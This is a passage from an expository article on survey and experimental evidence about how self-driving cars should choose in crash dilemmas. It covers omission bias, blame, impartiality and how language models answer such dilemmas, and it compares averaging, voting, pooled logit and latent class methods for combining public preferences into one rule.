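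This is fairly strong evidence that most of the Swedish constant has nothing to do with swerving, but it has weaknesses. Frank and colleagues ran the two studies one after the other on separate samples, so they did not randomise the path. Among observers with time to think, the people most like the Swedish respondents, 38.1% sacrificed the pedestrian when she was in the car's path and 29.1% when the car had to turn towards her, a larger gap than among the rest. With about a hundred people in each group, that difference isn't reliable either, but a true gap of that size would make A nearly a quarter of the combined constant.

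In a later study by Frank and colleagues, 128 people in a Danish laboratory each made 84 decisions about dilemmas that varied the car's default path, the numbers on each side, the presence of children and whether the pedestrians were jaywalking. Making the barrier the default multiplied the odds of sacrificing the pedestrians by 1.08, with an interval from 0.99 to 1.18. This estimate is slightly opposite to omission bias, but the interval is again compatible with no effect. The regression seems to treat all 10,752 decisions as independent, so the true interval is probably wider.

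The same experiment supports the Swedish result on blame. Jaywalking multiplied the odds of sacrificing the pedestrians by 3.63. Having two passengers instead of one multiplied them by 2.24, and having four instead of one multiplied them by 4.59. By interpolation, jaywalking counted for about as much as 2.3 extra passengers, close to the Swedish figure of 2.02 for a single jaywalker. A child among the pedestrians had about half the effect of a second passenger, less than the Swedish age effect of 1.56 passengers.

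However, F was much smaller in the laboratory. Observers with time to think sacrificed the pedestrians in 49.6% of decisions, while Swedish respondents did so in 22% when the pedestrians were lawful and 39% when they were jaywalking. The Danish participants were 25 years old on average, half the age of the Swedes, and faced a different mix of cases. The effect of blame seems to transfer between the surveys better than the constant does.

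F may partly reflect blame of car users. In another online study, with 302 people, Frank and colleagues moved the passenger from the left front seat to the back seat. The odds that participants sacrificed the pedestrian were 2.23 times as high when the passenger sat in the back. Participants apparently held a passenger in the left front seat partly responsible, even though the picture showed no steering wheel and the instructions stressed that the car drove itself. The effect came mainly from those who imagined themselves in the dilemma. Among people who imagined being the passenger, the share who sacrificed the pedestrian rose from 18% to 45%, but among observers it rose only from 26% to 29%. The Swedish survey asked people to judge as spectators, so this kind of blame probably explains little of its constant.

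### People on foot in both lanes

Reluctance to act looks stronger when nobody in the car is at risk. In *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019) asked 1,638 people about crashes with uncertain outcomes. In the first of their two experiments, described in the Society for Risk Analysis' *To Crash or Swerve?*, 872 people considered a pedestrian suddenly appearing in front of the car. The car can either brake in its lane, with a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of hitting her, or brake and swerve, with a 50% or an unknown chance of hitting a bystander on the pavement.

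More than 85% preferred the car to stay in its lane, and about 70% still did when the bystander's risk was unknown. When both people faced a 50% risk, participants found staying more acceptable than swerving, although expected deaths were equal. Habla and colleagues add that people considered staying a reasonable default even in some cases where it didn't minimise expected losses.

F cancels here because both possible victims are on foot, but only the person who steps into the road has accepted some risk. Sütfeld and colleagues think it common sense that the person on the pavement deserves more protection. The preference for staying in lane therefore mixes A with a preference for protecting people on the pavement. A version in which the car has left the road and could swerve back onto it would separate the two.

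In the second experiment, 766 people judged the car's choice after learning the outcome. If the car had stayed in its lane, their views did not depend on whether it had hit anyone. If it had swerved, about 40% preferred swerving when nobody was hurt and fewer than 20% when somebody was. A pure penalty for acting would be the same whether or not the swerve hurt anyone, so the drop favours a penalty that depends at least partly on harm. Hindsight may exaggerate the drop, because people who know that a swerve hit someone may conclude that the risk was higher than the car had estimated.

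Sütfeld and colleagues removed the difference between road and pavement. Their participants approached two obstacles in two lanes and chose which to spare. The computer drew the obstacles at random from animals and people of different ages and sexes. In this design, the model has separate terms for a preference for the left or right lane, a preference for the lane the car is already in, and a preference between victims. The left-right preference was close to zero. The preference for the car's current lane, the omission bias, was 1.4 on the logit scale in a study with 85 people (95% credible interval 0.4 to 2.6) and 0.6 in a study with 93 (−0.1 to 1.3).

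Sütfeld and colleagues call this effect subordinate, and it is small compared with the weight of more than 8 for being young. But when the choice is between two otherwise identical people, a lead of 1.4 means that 80% of drivers stay in their lane, and a lead of 0.6 means 65% do.

These participants steered the car themselves, while Frank and colleagues asked how a car should behave. People may be more reluctant to turn a wheel towards someone than to approve a program that does so. The two sets of results would also be consistent if people mainly use staying in lane to break ties. The default path would then hardly matter when the victims differ in a way people care about, such as one being in the car, but people would choose it when the victims are alike. In that case, staying in lane would be a poor reason to let three extra passengers die.

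### Inaction or obedience to a rule

Someone who refuses to let the car swerve may be following a rule against turning cars towards bystanders, or may prefer doing nothing whatever the rules require. In 2017, the psychologist Bertram Gawronski and colleagues proposed the CNI (consequences, norms, inaction) model to tell these motives apart. C is the probability that a person decides by consequences. If she doesn't, N is the probability that she follows the relevant norm. If she does neither, I is the probability that she does nothing.

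The method needs four kinds of dilemma. In two, a norm forbids the action, and in the other two, a norm requires it. Within each pair, acting does more good than harm in one case and more harm than good in the other. The last two columns of the table give invented results for two groups of people.

| Norm | Acting does more | Probability of acting | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids acting | Good | C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 50% | 50% |
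| Forbids acting | Harm | (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 20% | 20% |
| Requires acting | Good | C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 80% | 50% |
| Requires acting | Harm | (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 50% | 20% |

Subtracting the second row from the first gives C, which is 0.3 in both groups. Subtracting the second row from the fourth gives (1 − C)N, so N is 0.43 in Group 1 and zero in Group 2. The second row then gives I, which is 0.5 in Group 1 (no preference either way) and 0.71 in Group 2. The groups give identical answers in the first two dilemmas, but Group 1 follows rules and Group 2 avoids acting.

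The Swedish survey contains only those first two kinds of dilemma, if we assume a norm against swerving into pedestrians. In CONTROL, 35% of answers favoured swerving when the passengers had a majority of one, and 13% when the pedestrians did, which gives a C of 0.22. The remaining answers determine only the product (1 − N)(1 − I), which is 0.17. Respondents may have ignored norms and strongly preferred inaction (N = 0, I = 0.83), or followed a norm and had no preference for inaction (N = 0.67, I = 0.5). Distinguishing these possibilities would require cases where a rule requires the car to swerve, for example because a pedestrian is on a crossing in front of it.

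One weakness of the model is that C depends on how much is at stake, so it is not a fixed trait. With a majority of four instead of one, the same subtraction gives a C of 0.39. The researcher also decides in advance which outcome is better and what the norm requires. A respondent who disagrees, perhaps because she thinks that a swerving car endangers other people too, may act on consequences and still be counted as following a norm. Finally, the model allows norms to influence only people who have not already decided by consequences. Reversing these steps would give different values for the same answers.

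A defender of the Swedish constant might also object to treating inaction as an alternative to moral rules. Someone who follows the rule "do not kill by acting" will prefer inaction whenever acting kills. This objection has some force in the case of the falling rock, but less when people prefer inaction even though a norm requires the car to act. Sütfeld and colleagues cite the CNI research when they warn against equating inaction with deontological judgement. They also cite its finding that personal involvement makes people less sensitive to norms and more inclined towards inaction, which is consistent with the difference between steering a car and programming one.

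### What a forced answer leaves out

When Bigman and Gray let people choose to treat children and the elderly equally, most did. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that "equally" was too vague. Following the philosopher Bernard Gert, they call a choice impartial if certain considerations have no influence on it. A car that is impartial about age ignores age, but it still needs a rule for deciding whom to hit, such as choosing at random, alternating between groups or staying in lane.

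In one study, 102 people each answered nine questions about whether to save a child or an elderly person, a doctor or a homeless person, or a man or a woman. For each question, they could choose to save one, save the other, or follow one of the three impartial rules.

| Question | Chose the impartial option |
|---|---|
| All questions | 68% |
| Impartial option was inaction | 76% |
| Impartial option was random choice | 67% |
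| Impartial option was alternation | 61% |
| Man or woman | 90% |
| Doctor or homeless person | 74% |
| Child or elderly person | 41% |

Inaction was the most popular way of being impartial. People who refuse to let a car select its victims will therefore often tell it to stay in its lane, and their refusal will appear as a penalty on swerving in a choice model. Some of the 53% of the Swedish CONTROL group who always chose to continue may have reasoned this way, although the people in their scenarios differed only in number and in whether they were inside or outside the car. A survey could test this by offering a coin toss, which people who want impartiality should accept but people who object to swerving should refuse, because the car would swerve half the time.

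Each of these rules can kill more people than necessary. A coin toss between one person and three kills two people on average, even though the car could kill just one. Paulo and colleagues also describe a car heading for a mother and child. It could swerve left and kill only the child or right and kill only the mother, but strict inaction would kill both. The researchers suggest combining rules, so that the car first discards options that kill more people than necessary and then chooses at random among the rest.

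Age is the exception to the preference for impartiality, but support for an age weight depends heavily on how the alternative is described. In this study 59% would save the child, compared with 22% and 39% in Bigman and Gray's two studies. Paulo and colleagues attribute the difference to wording, since their participants had to accept a concrete rule, while Bigman and Gray's could endorse equality in general. A small sample may also have contributed.

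If Bigman and Gray's respondents with and without the equality option were alike, about 96% of those who chose equality would have picked the child when they had to pick someone. If they had been indifferent, only about half would have. So a forced choice can reveal a real leaning towards the child even in people who don't want the car to use age, and a single age weight can't represent both the leaning and that wish. This also weakens the Moral Machine team's reply that its users stood by their preference for the young.

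None of this much weakens the case for weighting blame. Paulo and colleagues did not test jaywalking, and they expect some people would reject impartiality when one of the victims caused the danger.

### How easily the answers move

The weights depend to some extent on the drawing, the respondent's imagined role and the time allowed. They shouldn't depend on any of these if they record settled moral views.

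In one case, the drawing shown to participants reversed the effect of blame. In an online study of 608 people by Frank and colleagues, participants sacrificed a pedestrian crossing at a red light less often than one crossing lawfully (odds ratio 0.61). The researchers then noticed that the light could have been meant for the car. For the Danish experiment they drew a green light for the car and two red ones for pedestrians, and the odds ratio rose to 3.63. The ambiguous light is a good explanation for the reversal, although the researchers proposed it after seeing the first result. A blame adjustment estimated from the first drawing would have made cars protect jaywalkers more than people who obey the lights.

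The role people imagine themselves in also affects their judgments. In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021) asked 325 people to judge as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer whether a car should sacrifice one passenger to save one, two, five or ten pedestrians. People judging as pedestrians were the most willing to sacrifice the passenger and those judging as passengers the least, regardless of how many pedestrians would be saved. In the Danish laboratory, imagining oneself as a passenger instead of a pedestrian multiplied the odds of sacrificing the pedestrians by 2.87, a larger effect than adding a second passenger.

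This selfishness has limits. Mayer and colleagues found that most people would give up their own life to save several others, and indirect questioning gave no sign that they said so only to look good. It still made sense for the Swedish survey to ask people to judge as spectators, since a survey that leaves the role open will get a mixture of answers from different roles.

Severe time pressure seems mainly to make answers less consistent. In their second study, Sütfeld and colleagues cut the time for each decision from about 4 seconds to between 1.2 and 1.6 seconds.

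| Term | Estimate | Change under severe time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Young rather than adult | 8.1 | −3.0 |
| Elderly rather than adult | −6.9 | +2.5 |
| Female rather than male | 2.6 | −1.0 |
| Staying in lane | 0.6 | −0.2 |

Every term shrank by roughly a third, although the last two changes are uncertain. The ratios between the terms hardly changed, which is what a larger scale would produce. Sütfeld and colleagues also found that virtual reality and text gave similar answers, except that old people counted for more when participants saw them on a road than when they read the word "elderly". The word may make age the only thing people know about the victim, or participants may have mistaken some of the old figures in virtual reality for younger adults.

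Frank and colleagues found a different effect of time pressure. Of the people with five seconds to decide, 21.5% sacrificed the pedestrian, compared with 36.5% of those with thirty. Extra randomness would have pulled the share towards 50%, so hurried people seem to have favoured pedestrians more strongly. But the researchers excluded a quarter of the participants for answering too slowly in the hurried group or too quickly in the other. If people who are sure the car should spare the pedestrian decide fast, these exclusions would have removed them from the unhurried group and kept them in the hurried one. The Danish experiment enforced its time limits and excluded nobody. Its gap among observers was smaller, 39% against 50%.

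The Swedish respondents had no time limit, but they answered ten questions on a single page in one sitting. A random parameter logit treats whatever stays the same across a person's ten answers as that person's preference. A passing mood, or brief annoyance with self-driving cars, would also stay the same for five minutes. The large spread in the constant may therefore partly reflect moods that would be gone a week later. Separating these moods from lasting disagreement would require asking the same people the same questions again.

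### Language models given the same test

Some engineers want large language models to make driving decisions, so researchers have begun to estimate utility functions for these models too. In *Where is morality on wheels?*, Xu, Sengar and colleagues (2025) gave 13,122 crash dilemmas to four versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and to Mistral-Large. All five models date from 2023 or 2024, so their answers may not carry over to current ones. In each dilemma, the car's brakes have failed, and it will hit pedestrians if it stays on course or a concrete barrier if it swerves. The groups of passengers and pedestrians each have two, four or six people. The dilemmas also vary their age, sex and risk of death, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

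Mistral-Large and GPT-4o mini saved the pedestrians every time, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo nearly every time. The pedestrians faced a higher risk on average, so a harm-minimising rule would usually have saved them too. But in 19 of the 81 combinations of group size and risk (23% of the dilemmas), more passengers than pedestrians would be expected to die, so the rule would have saved the passengers where Mistral-Large and GPT-4o mini saved the pedestrians.

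A choice model can't measure the strength of a preference that holds in every case, a problem that also affects Swedish respondents who always continued. Xu and colleagues could therefore fit a useful logit only to the original GPT-4. Its constant for hitting pedestrians was −10.1, which they took as support for a built-in priority for pedestrian safety. The constant alone is misleading because it describes a dilemma in which both groups have no members and no risk. A better test puts four people on each side, half of them young and half of them women, all with a 60% risk of death. The published coefficients then give GPT-4 a 0.4% or 5.5% probability of hitting the pedestrians, depending on how they were crossing. GPT-4 therefore still strongly prefers to spare pedestrians when the two groups are otherwise equal.

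It is unclear which figure applies to crossing legally and which to jaywalking. Xu and colleagues describe their decision tree as if GPT-4 were more willing to hit law-abiding pedestrians than jaywalkers. They probably swapped the labels, but the sign of this weight is not reliable enough to use until someone checks the data.

The researchers also tested the wording of their prompt on 100 dilemmas over five rounds and revised it until the answers were stable. This is reasonable preparation, but some of the models' consistency may come from the choice of prompt.

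The two-term model can explain why the models nearly always swerve while the Swedish respondents mostly wanted the car to stay in its lane, because the passengers die in both cases. The Swedish constant is A + F, while the models' preference reflects F − A, which must be positive. Concern for pedestrians therefore outweighs any reluctance to swerve in these models, but they could still have a considerable omission bias. Xu and colleagues could test for this by rerunning the same 13,122 dilemmas with the barrier in the car's lane and the pedestrians in the other.

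## Combining many people's preferences into one rule

Even if a better survey separated reluctance to act from concern for pedestrians, and everybody answered it carefully, people would still disagree, and a car needs one rule. In the Swedish CONTROL group, 53% of respondents always continued, 8% always swerved and 24% always saved the larger group.

Blame seems to have changed this mix by moving people from always continuing to always swerving, without making more of them count lives. When the pedestrians were children, nearly half of the people who would otherwise have counted lives apparently did not.

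### An average or a majority vote

A designer can average everyone's coefficients and give the car the result, or let people vote on each dilemma. When the choice in CONTROL is between five passengers and one pedestrian, the average coefficients give a break-even number of 4.38, so the car swerves. A majority vote narrowly gives the same result. The appendix to the article by Habla and colleagues shows that 51.7% of the answers in this case were to swerve, even though 53% of respondents always continued.

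Both percentages can be right because each respondent saw only one of three tables. Some of the people who always continued were probably never asked about five against one. The majority is also too small to be strong evidence, since the margin of error would be between four and five percentage points even if all 445 people in the group had answered.

The appendix groups the other cases by the difference between the numbers of passengers and pedestrians. The average coefficients and the vote lead to different choices only in BLAME, when there is one more passenger than pedestrians. In that group, 51.6% of answers were to swerve, which is also nearly a tie, while the average coefficients keep the car in its lane with two passengers against one pedestrian, three against two, and four against three.

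Because the fitted model's distributions are symmetric, its average preference always matches the majority's, so it could not have revealed a larger conflict between the two. Real opinions can be lopsided. Suppose five people value all lives equally but put different penalties on swerving, worth 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10 lives. The average penalty is 4. With four passengers and one pedestrian, swerving saves three extra lives, so a rule using the average penalty would keep the car in its lane, but the five people would vote three to two for swerving.

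Averaging lets two people with strong views outweigh three with weak ones. A survey with at most five people on each side can't measure strong views, so averaging is unreliable here, even though it seems right to consider how much people care. If the last two people had penalties of 100 instead of 10, they would give the same answers, but the average would rise to 40 and no ordinary car would ever swerve. One person with an absolute objection would make the average infinite. For the Swedes who always continued, the assumed bell curve determines the size of their constants. A vote avoids this problem because it uses only the direction of each person's preference.

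### How an average can mislead

An average can also unintentionally give some people more influence than others. Estimates depend on the scale, so people who answer consistently get larger coefficients than people who answer erratically. In this invented example, Karin answers consistently, while Lars and Maja do not.

| | True penalty on swerving, in lives | Estimated penalty | Estimated weight on a life |
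|---|---|---|---|
| Karin | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Lars | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Maja | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average | 1 | 3 | 1.33 |

The true penalties average 1, but the averaged estimates imply a penalty of 3 / 1.33 = 2.25. With three passengers and one pedestrian, swerving saves two extra lives. That is less than 2.25, so a car using the averaged estimates would stay in its lane, even though two of the three people want it to swerve and the average of their true penalties also favors swerving.

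The designer can prevent this by dividing each person's estimates by the weight that person puts on a life before averaging. Another common correction treats each person's estimates as a vector and scales all the vectors to the same length. That produces a penalty of 0.41 instead of 1, so giving everyone an equal say still requires choosing what "equal" means.

An averaged rule may also match few people's preferences. The BLAME coefficients make the car save the larger group in 17 of the 20 possible cases with unequal groups, but only 23% of the Swedish respondents always saved the larger group when pedestrians jaywalked. The average favors the larger group largely because people who always continued and people who always swerved offset one another. The rule may be an acceptable compromise, but it would be misleading to present it as what people think.

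Finally, the sample may not match the population. Suppose young men put no penalty on swerving and everyone else puts a penalty of 4 lives on it. If young men are 70% of a website's visitors but 25% of the population, the average penalty is 1.2 lives on the website and 3 in the population. If swerving would save two extra lives, a car using the website's average would swerve, but a car using the population's average would not.

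Reweighting the sample corrects this error only if opinions vary with a trait the researcher recorded. In Sweden, age, sex and income did not predict who would save the larger group, so reweighting by them would change little. It would not correct for self-selection either. The Swedish sample also covered only people aged 18 to 75, so it excluded ten-year-olds, even though one version of the survey was about their lives.

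### A voting system for 1.3 million people

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a complete decision rule from the Moral Machine data. They used 18.3 million answers from 1.3 million people, about 14 each. Their method collects people's answers, learns a model of each person's preferences, combines these models, and uses the result to make decisions.

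The system describes each possible outcome of a crash as a list of features, x. These record whether the people at risk are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many there are of each of the website's twenty characters, and the total number. The website also varied whether the car swerved, but the list has no feature for this. By leaving it out, the designers excluded any aversion to acting from the system before they counted anyone's preferences.

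A person's utility for an outcome is a weighted sum of the features, β·x, plus a random part with a normal distribution. The probability that she prefers outcome x to outcome z is

P(x over z) = Φ(β·(x − z))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. This works much like the logit formula, with a slightly different curve.

Fourteen answers are too few to learn more than twenty weights. Usually some set of weights will predict all 14 answers correctly, and doubling those weights will make the same answers even more probable under the model. The search for the best estimates then never ends unless the researcher adds a rule to stop it. Noothigattu and colleagues admit that 14 answers may not give accurate models. In their simulations with 20 features, models learned from 30 answers per person picked the correct winner among five options 74.6% of the time, and 100 answers raised this to 88.2%.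 They add that later work improved predictions by assuming that everyone's weights come from a common distribution, so that other people's answers help estimate each person's weights.

In the third step, the system averages the weights of all N people:

β(average) = (β(1) + β(2) + … + β(N)) / N

The individual models are averaged into one because a car about to crash doesn't have time to evaluate 1.3 million models. In the last step, the car calculates β(average)·x for every available option and chooses the option with the highest value.

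The combined model implies what share of an imaginary population holds each possible ranking of the options, and any voting rule can be applied to that population. Although different rules can elect different winners in general, Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the option with the highest average utility wins or ties here under any rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalises an option for rising in someone's ranking. The proof relies on the fact that, in this model, if x has a higher average utility than y, any ranking with x above y is at least as common as the same ranking with the two swapped. A rule that meets these conditions therefore won't favour y over x.

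They also prove that the choice is stable when options disappear, which matters for a car whose paths may suddenly become blocked. Their counterexample shows how the choice can change without this stability. Half the voters rank five options x, u, v, y, w, and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. The Borda count, a voting rule, gives four points for first place, three for second and so on. Counting one voter from each half, x gets 6 points and y gets 5, so x wins. If u and v become unavailable, x gets 2 points and y gets 3, so losing two options it was not going to take would make the car switch from x to y.

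These guarantees apply to the imaginary population, not the real one. The third step removes lasting disagreement, so everyone in the combined model has the same average utilities and differs only by random error. Suppose the five people with penalties of 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10 went through this system. Three of them would vote to swerve in the four-against-one case, but every voting rule would keep the car in its lane because it would be applied to the average penalty of 4.

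Noothigattu and colleagues tested how much this matters on 3,000 dilemmas. They compared the combined model's choice with a Borda count among individual models drawn at random. The two agreed in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options, where a Borda count is a majority vote, and in 95.1% of those with ten. So averages and votes rarely conflict on this kind of dilemma, as in the Swedish data. But the researchers treated the individual models as correct, so the test doesn't measure errors from learning each one from 14 answers.

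### Minorities and strategic answers

Averaging gives a minority some influence, though less than its numbers would suggest. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analyse the system with a population of two groups. Everyone in a group has the same weights, which they draw as an arrow of length 1. The angle between two arrows determines how often the groups disagree:

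share of dilemmas in dispute = angle / 180°

A right angle between the two arrows means that the groups disagree about half of all dilemmas, assuming every kind of dilemma is equally likely. In real crashes, some kinds are more common than others. The average of the two arrows points between them, closer to the majority's. The table, calculated from the paper's formulas, shows how often a minority of 30% gets its way when everyone answers honestly.

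| Dilemmas on which the groups disagree | Disputes that the 30% minority wins |
|---|---|
| One third | 28% |
| Half | 26% |
| Two thirds | 21% |
| Five sixths | 13% |

Under averaging, a minority does worst when it disagrees most with the majority, which is when it most needs protection. But this is a weak reason to prefer a majority vote, because a 30% minority that votes as a bloc against everyone else loses every dispute.

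Dishonest answers are a bigger threat to averaging. Suppose 70% of people care only about the number of lives and 30% care only about sparing pedestrians who cross legally. Their arrows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the honest average is (0.7, 0.3). Now the majority reports (0.90, −0.43), as if it wanted the car to hit people who obey the lights. The new average is

0.7 × (0.90, −0.43) + 0.3 × (0, 1) = (0.63, 0)

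The car's rule no longer considers lawful crossing, and the majority wins every dispute. Feffer and colleagues prove that a majority can always secure this result, whatever the minority reports. If each group settles on one answer and neither gains by changing it, the majority wins every dispute. When the groups are close in size and have nearly opposite preferences, no such settled outcome exists, and each group keeps having a reason to change its answers.

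According to an informal argument in the same paper, the groups don't have to conspire, because each person only needs to know how large the groups are and which way the average leans. Visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to lie, since their answers weren't going to control any car. But if a government announced that a survey would set the rule for every car, campaigns would have a reason to lie, and they could use opinion polls to work out how far to exaggerate.

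Feffer and colleagues consider two remedies. One is to take the median of each weight instead of the average. This removes the incentive to lie in their two-group case, but the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. The other is to pick one person at random and use that person's weights. Nobody gains by lying, and a minority of 30% decides 30% of the time. Economists have long found this unattractive because it leaves so much to chance. In the Swedish data, for example, 13% of answers in CONTROL had the car swerve when there was one passenger and five pedestrians, so a car that drew a respondent at random for each crash would kill five people to save one about one time in eight.

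### One model fitted to everybody

Researchers often skip the individual models and fit a single logit to everyone's answers, as Habla and colleagues did for comparison. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what happens when such a model leaves out differences between people. The paper is about training chatbots on human ratings, but the same mathematics applies to any pooled logit that gives each option its own utility.

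Suppose a car can hit a barrier and kill its passenger, hit a pedestrian in the road, or hit one on the pavement. In an invented population, 60% of people prioritize protecting pedestrians and rank the options, from best to worst, as barrier, road, pavement. The other 40% prioritize protecting the passenger and rank them road, pavement, barrier. A survey asks about each pair of options equally often.

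| Option | Wins against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier | 60% and 60% | 60% |
| Road | 40% and 100% | 70% |
| Pavement | 40% and 0% | 20% |

Most people would choose the barrier over either of the other options. But the pooled logit gives the highest utility to hitting the pedestrian in the road, and predicts that about 58% of people prefer this to the barrier, when only 40% do. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a pooled logit always ranks options by the average share of comparisons each one wins (the last column), which is a form of the Borda count.

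The pavement option causes the problem because everyone prefers hitting someone in the road to hitting someone on the pavement, so the road option wins every comparison between the two. If the survey had asked only about the barrier and the road, the barrier would have won. The researcher's choice of questions can therefore change which of two options the car's utility function ranks higher, even if nobody's opinion changes.

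It also gives people a reason to lie. If the 60% who put pedestrians first pretended to prefer the pavement to the road, the averages would be 60% for the barrier, 50% for the pavement and 40% for the road. The barrier, which is their first choice, would then win.

A pooled logit is less dangerous when people's differences look like random noise of the same size for every option, because under mild conditions it then ranks options by their average utility across the population. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can recover this ranking in every case from anonymous comparisons, however many there are. If 80% of people slightly prefer one option and 20% very strongly prefer the other, the comparisons show the 80 to 20 split but not how strongly each group feels.

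The Swedish survey is more informative because it recorded which ten answers came from each person and varied the number of lives. A respondent who swerves to save one more life than is lost shows a smaller penalty for swerving than one who swerves only to save four more. The random parameter logit uses this information, but it can't determine whether one life matters as much to one respondent as to another. Adding up their utilities therefore requires a moral assumption that they count equally.

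### Ignoring a unanimous preference

A pooled model can even contradict a preference that everyone shares. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) tested models that score each option by a weighted sum of its features, as most of the functions for cars do, against basic requirements from voting theory. One is Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers x to y, the rule should rank x above y. Another is pairwise majority consistency: if the majority's preferences on all the pairs fit together into one ranking, and some set of weights can produce that ranking, the rule should return it.

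The logit fails both, and so does a broad class of similar methods. A small invented survey shows how it can happen. Of the respondents, 80% would rather save pedestrians than the same number of passengers, and 20% would do the reverse. Everyone would also like to avoid wrecking a parked car, but nobody cares about it as much as a life. The survey has two questions:

- Should the car save one pedestrian instead of one passenger?
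- Should it save three pedestrians instead of three passengers, if this also spares a parked car?

The same 80% of people agree both times. In the logit formula, a share of 80% means a lead of 1.39, so the first answer gives a weight of 1.39 to each pedestrian saved instead of a passenger. Three such pedestrians should produce a lead of 4.16, but the lead in the second answer is only 1.39. The model therefore gives the parked car a weight of −2.77, which would mean that people want to wreck parked cars.

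A direct question about the parked car would correct this mistake. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that this remedy fails in the proof of the general result, which uses two nearly identical options, such as two paths that leave slightly different scratches on the car. Everyone prefers the same one, but the model still ranks them wrongly because the error reduces its accuracy by less than it gains from fitting the other answers better.

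The averaging system of Noothigattu and colleagues does not have this fault, because if every person's weights favour x over y, the average of those weights does too. The system can still overrule a majority, as the five-person example showed, and it depends on learning each person's weights correctly.

Recent papers have tried to fix the pooled models. According to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), Ge and colleagues adapted another kind of voting rule to linear models and so met both requirements. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a learning algorithm that violates the requirements less often than the linear logit on invented and real data, though running it efficiently with many options remains an open problem. Work from 2025 addressed near-copies. In the pavement example, adding several almost identical pavement options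 would give the road option even more easy wins. Weighting the comparisons differently when fitting the model can prevent this. None of these papers used crash dilemmas, so nobody knows how often a model fitted to real crash surveys breaks either requirement.

### A few classes instead of one average

A designer can also keep the disagreement in the model. A latent class model assumes that the population consists of a few groups, each with its own weights, and estimates the groups' sizes and weights together. The probability of a choice is

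P(swerve) = Σ s(c) × L(c)

where s(c) is the share of people in class c and L(c) is the logit probability with that class's weights. The researcher doesn't know in advance who belongs to which class. Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus proposed using latent classes for moral choices by machines in 2021. Noothigattu and colleagues also suggest replacing their single average with a small number of models, but leave open how to combine them.

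A latent class model should suit the Swedish answers better than a bell curve does. In CONTROL, 85% of respondents seem to belong to one of three types: those who always continue, always swerve or save the larger group. A bell curve puts most people near the average constant and fewer further away. Habla and colleagues did not report a latent class model, so the three types are only a count of answer patterns. An estimated model might divide people differently. The researcher would also have to choose the number of classes, and the constant of a class that always continues would be no easier to measure.

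The classes describe how people disagree, but a designer still has to choose how to combine their preferences. Adding up the classes' utilities in proportion to their size gives the same result as using the average coefficients, because the utility function is a weighted sum, so getting a different result requires another method.

One possibility is to rescale each class's utilities so that its best option scores 1 and its worst scores 0. With two options, this is a majority vote. With three, a compromise can win. Suppose 55% of people want the car to stay in its lane and 45% want it to swerve, but both classes give a score of 0.8 to scraping along the barrier, which would injure everyone. Staying averages 0.55, swerving 0.45 and scraping 0.8, so the car scrapes the barrier, whereas a vote on first choices would have kept it in its lane. The rescaling also stops a class from gaining influence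 by answering more consistently, but it makes each class's scores depend on which options are available.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest estimating a distribution of utilities for each option instead of one number. A wide distribution shows the designer that people disagree. A cautious system can also avoid options that some people rate very badly, which is useful when a harmless alternative exists. In a crash dilemma, every option will probably get a very bad rating from someone, so the distribution is more useful for helping an engineer review the rule than for helping the car choose.

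### Whether public opinion should decide

All of these methods assume that the public's preferences should set the rule. Noothigattu and colleagues defend this as the best available substitute for moral principles that everyone accepts. Philosophers have argued over such principles for centuries, and self-driving cars need a rule before that debate is settled. Noothigattu and colleagues also cite Vincent Conitzer and colleagues, who think that combining many people's moral views may give better results than relying on any one person's, because individual mistakes cancel out.

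Combining many people's answers cancels out their mistakes only if they make different ones. If Baron is right that omission bias is an overextended rule, most people err in the same direction, and a survey of ten million people would show the same error as a survey of a thousand. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022), a follow-up to the voting system, looks for methods that come as close as possible to an approximate true principle. These methods have the same problem, because combining answers cannot remove a bias that nearly all the answers share.

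*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) rejects the comparison with measurement altogether. In a contest Francis Galton described in 1907, people guessed the weight of an ox, and their average came very close. Anyone can check an ox's weight on a scale, but there is no such check for a moral judgement. Popularity doesn't make a judgement right either, and the paper gives the example of widespread hostility towards Roma people in parts of Europe.

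Kim and colleagues make a related objection to the word "utility". A utilitarian wants to maximise something valuable in itself, such as happiness. The utilities that researchers infer from the Moral Machine only measure what people prefer. Arguments for utilitarianism therefore don't justify a car that maximises these utilities, even though the formulas look alike.

These objections are convincing against anyone who treats a survey as evidence of what is right. They are less convincing against the political argument that pedestrians and people in cars should have a say in the rule, even if their preferences are mistaken, because they will bear the risk. In the same way, they have a say in speed limits that an expert might set differently.

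But a survey lacks much of what gives an election its authority. The Swedes answered within minutes, without hearing opposing arguments, and nobody told them that their answers would bind anyone. An election also takes place within limits, such as constitutional rights, that a majority can't easily remove. For this reason, Feffer and colleagues recommend discussion alongside voting, especially when a minority stands to lose. People might choose a different constant after discussing it at length.

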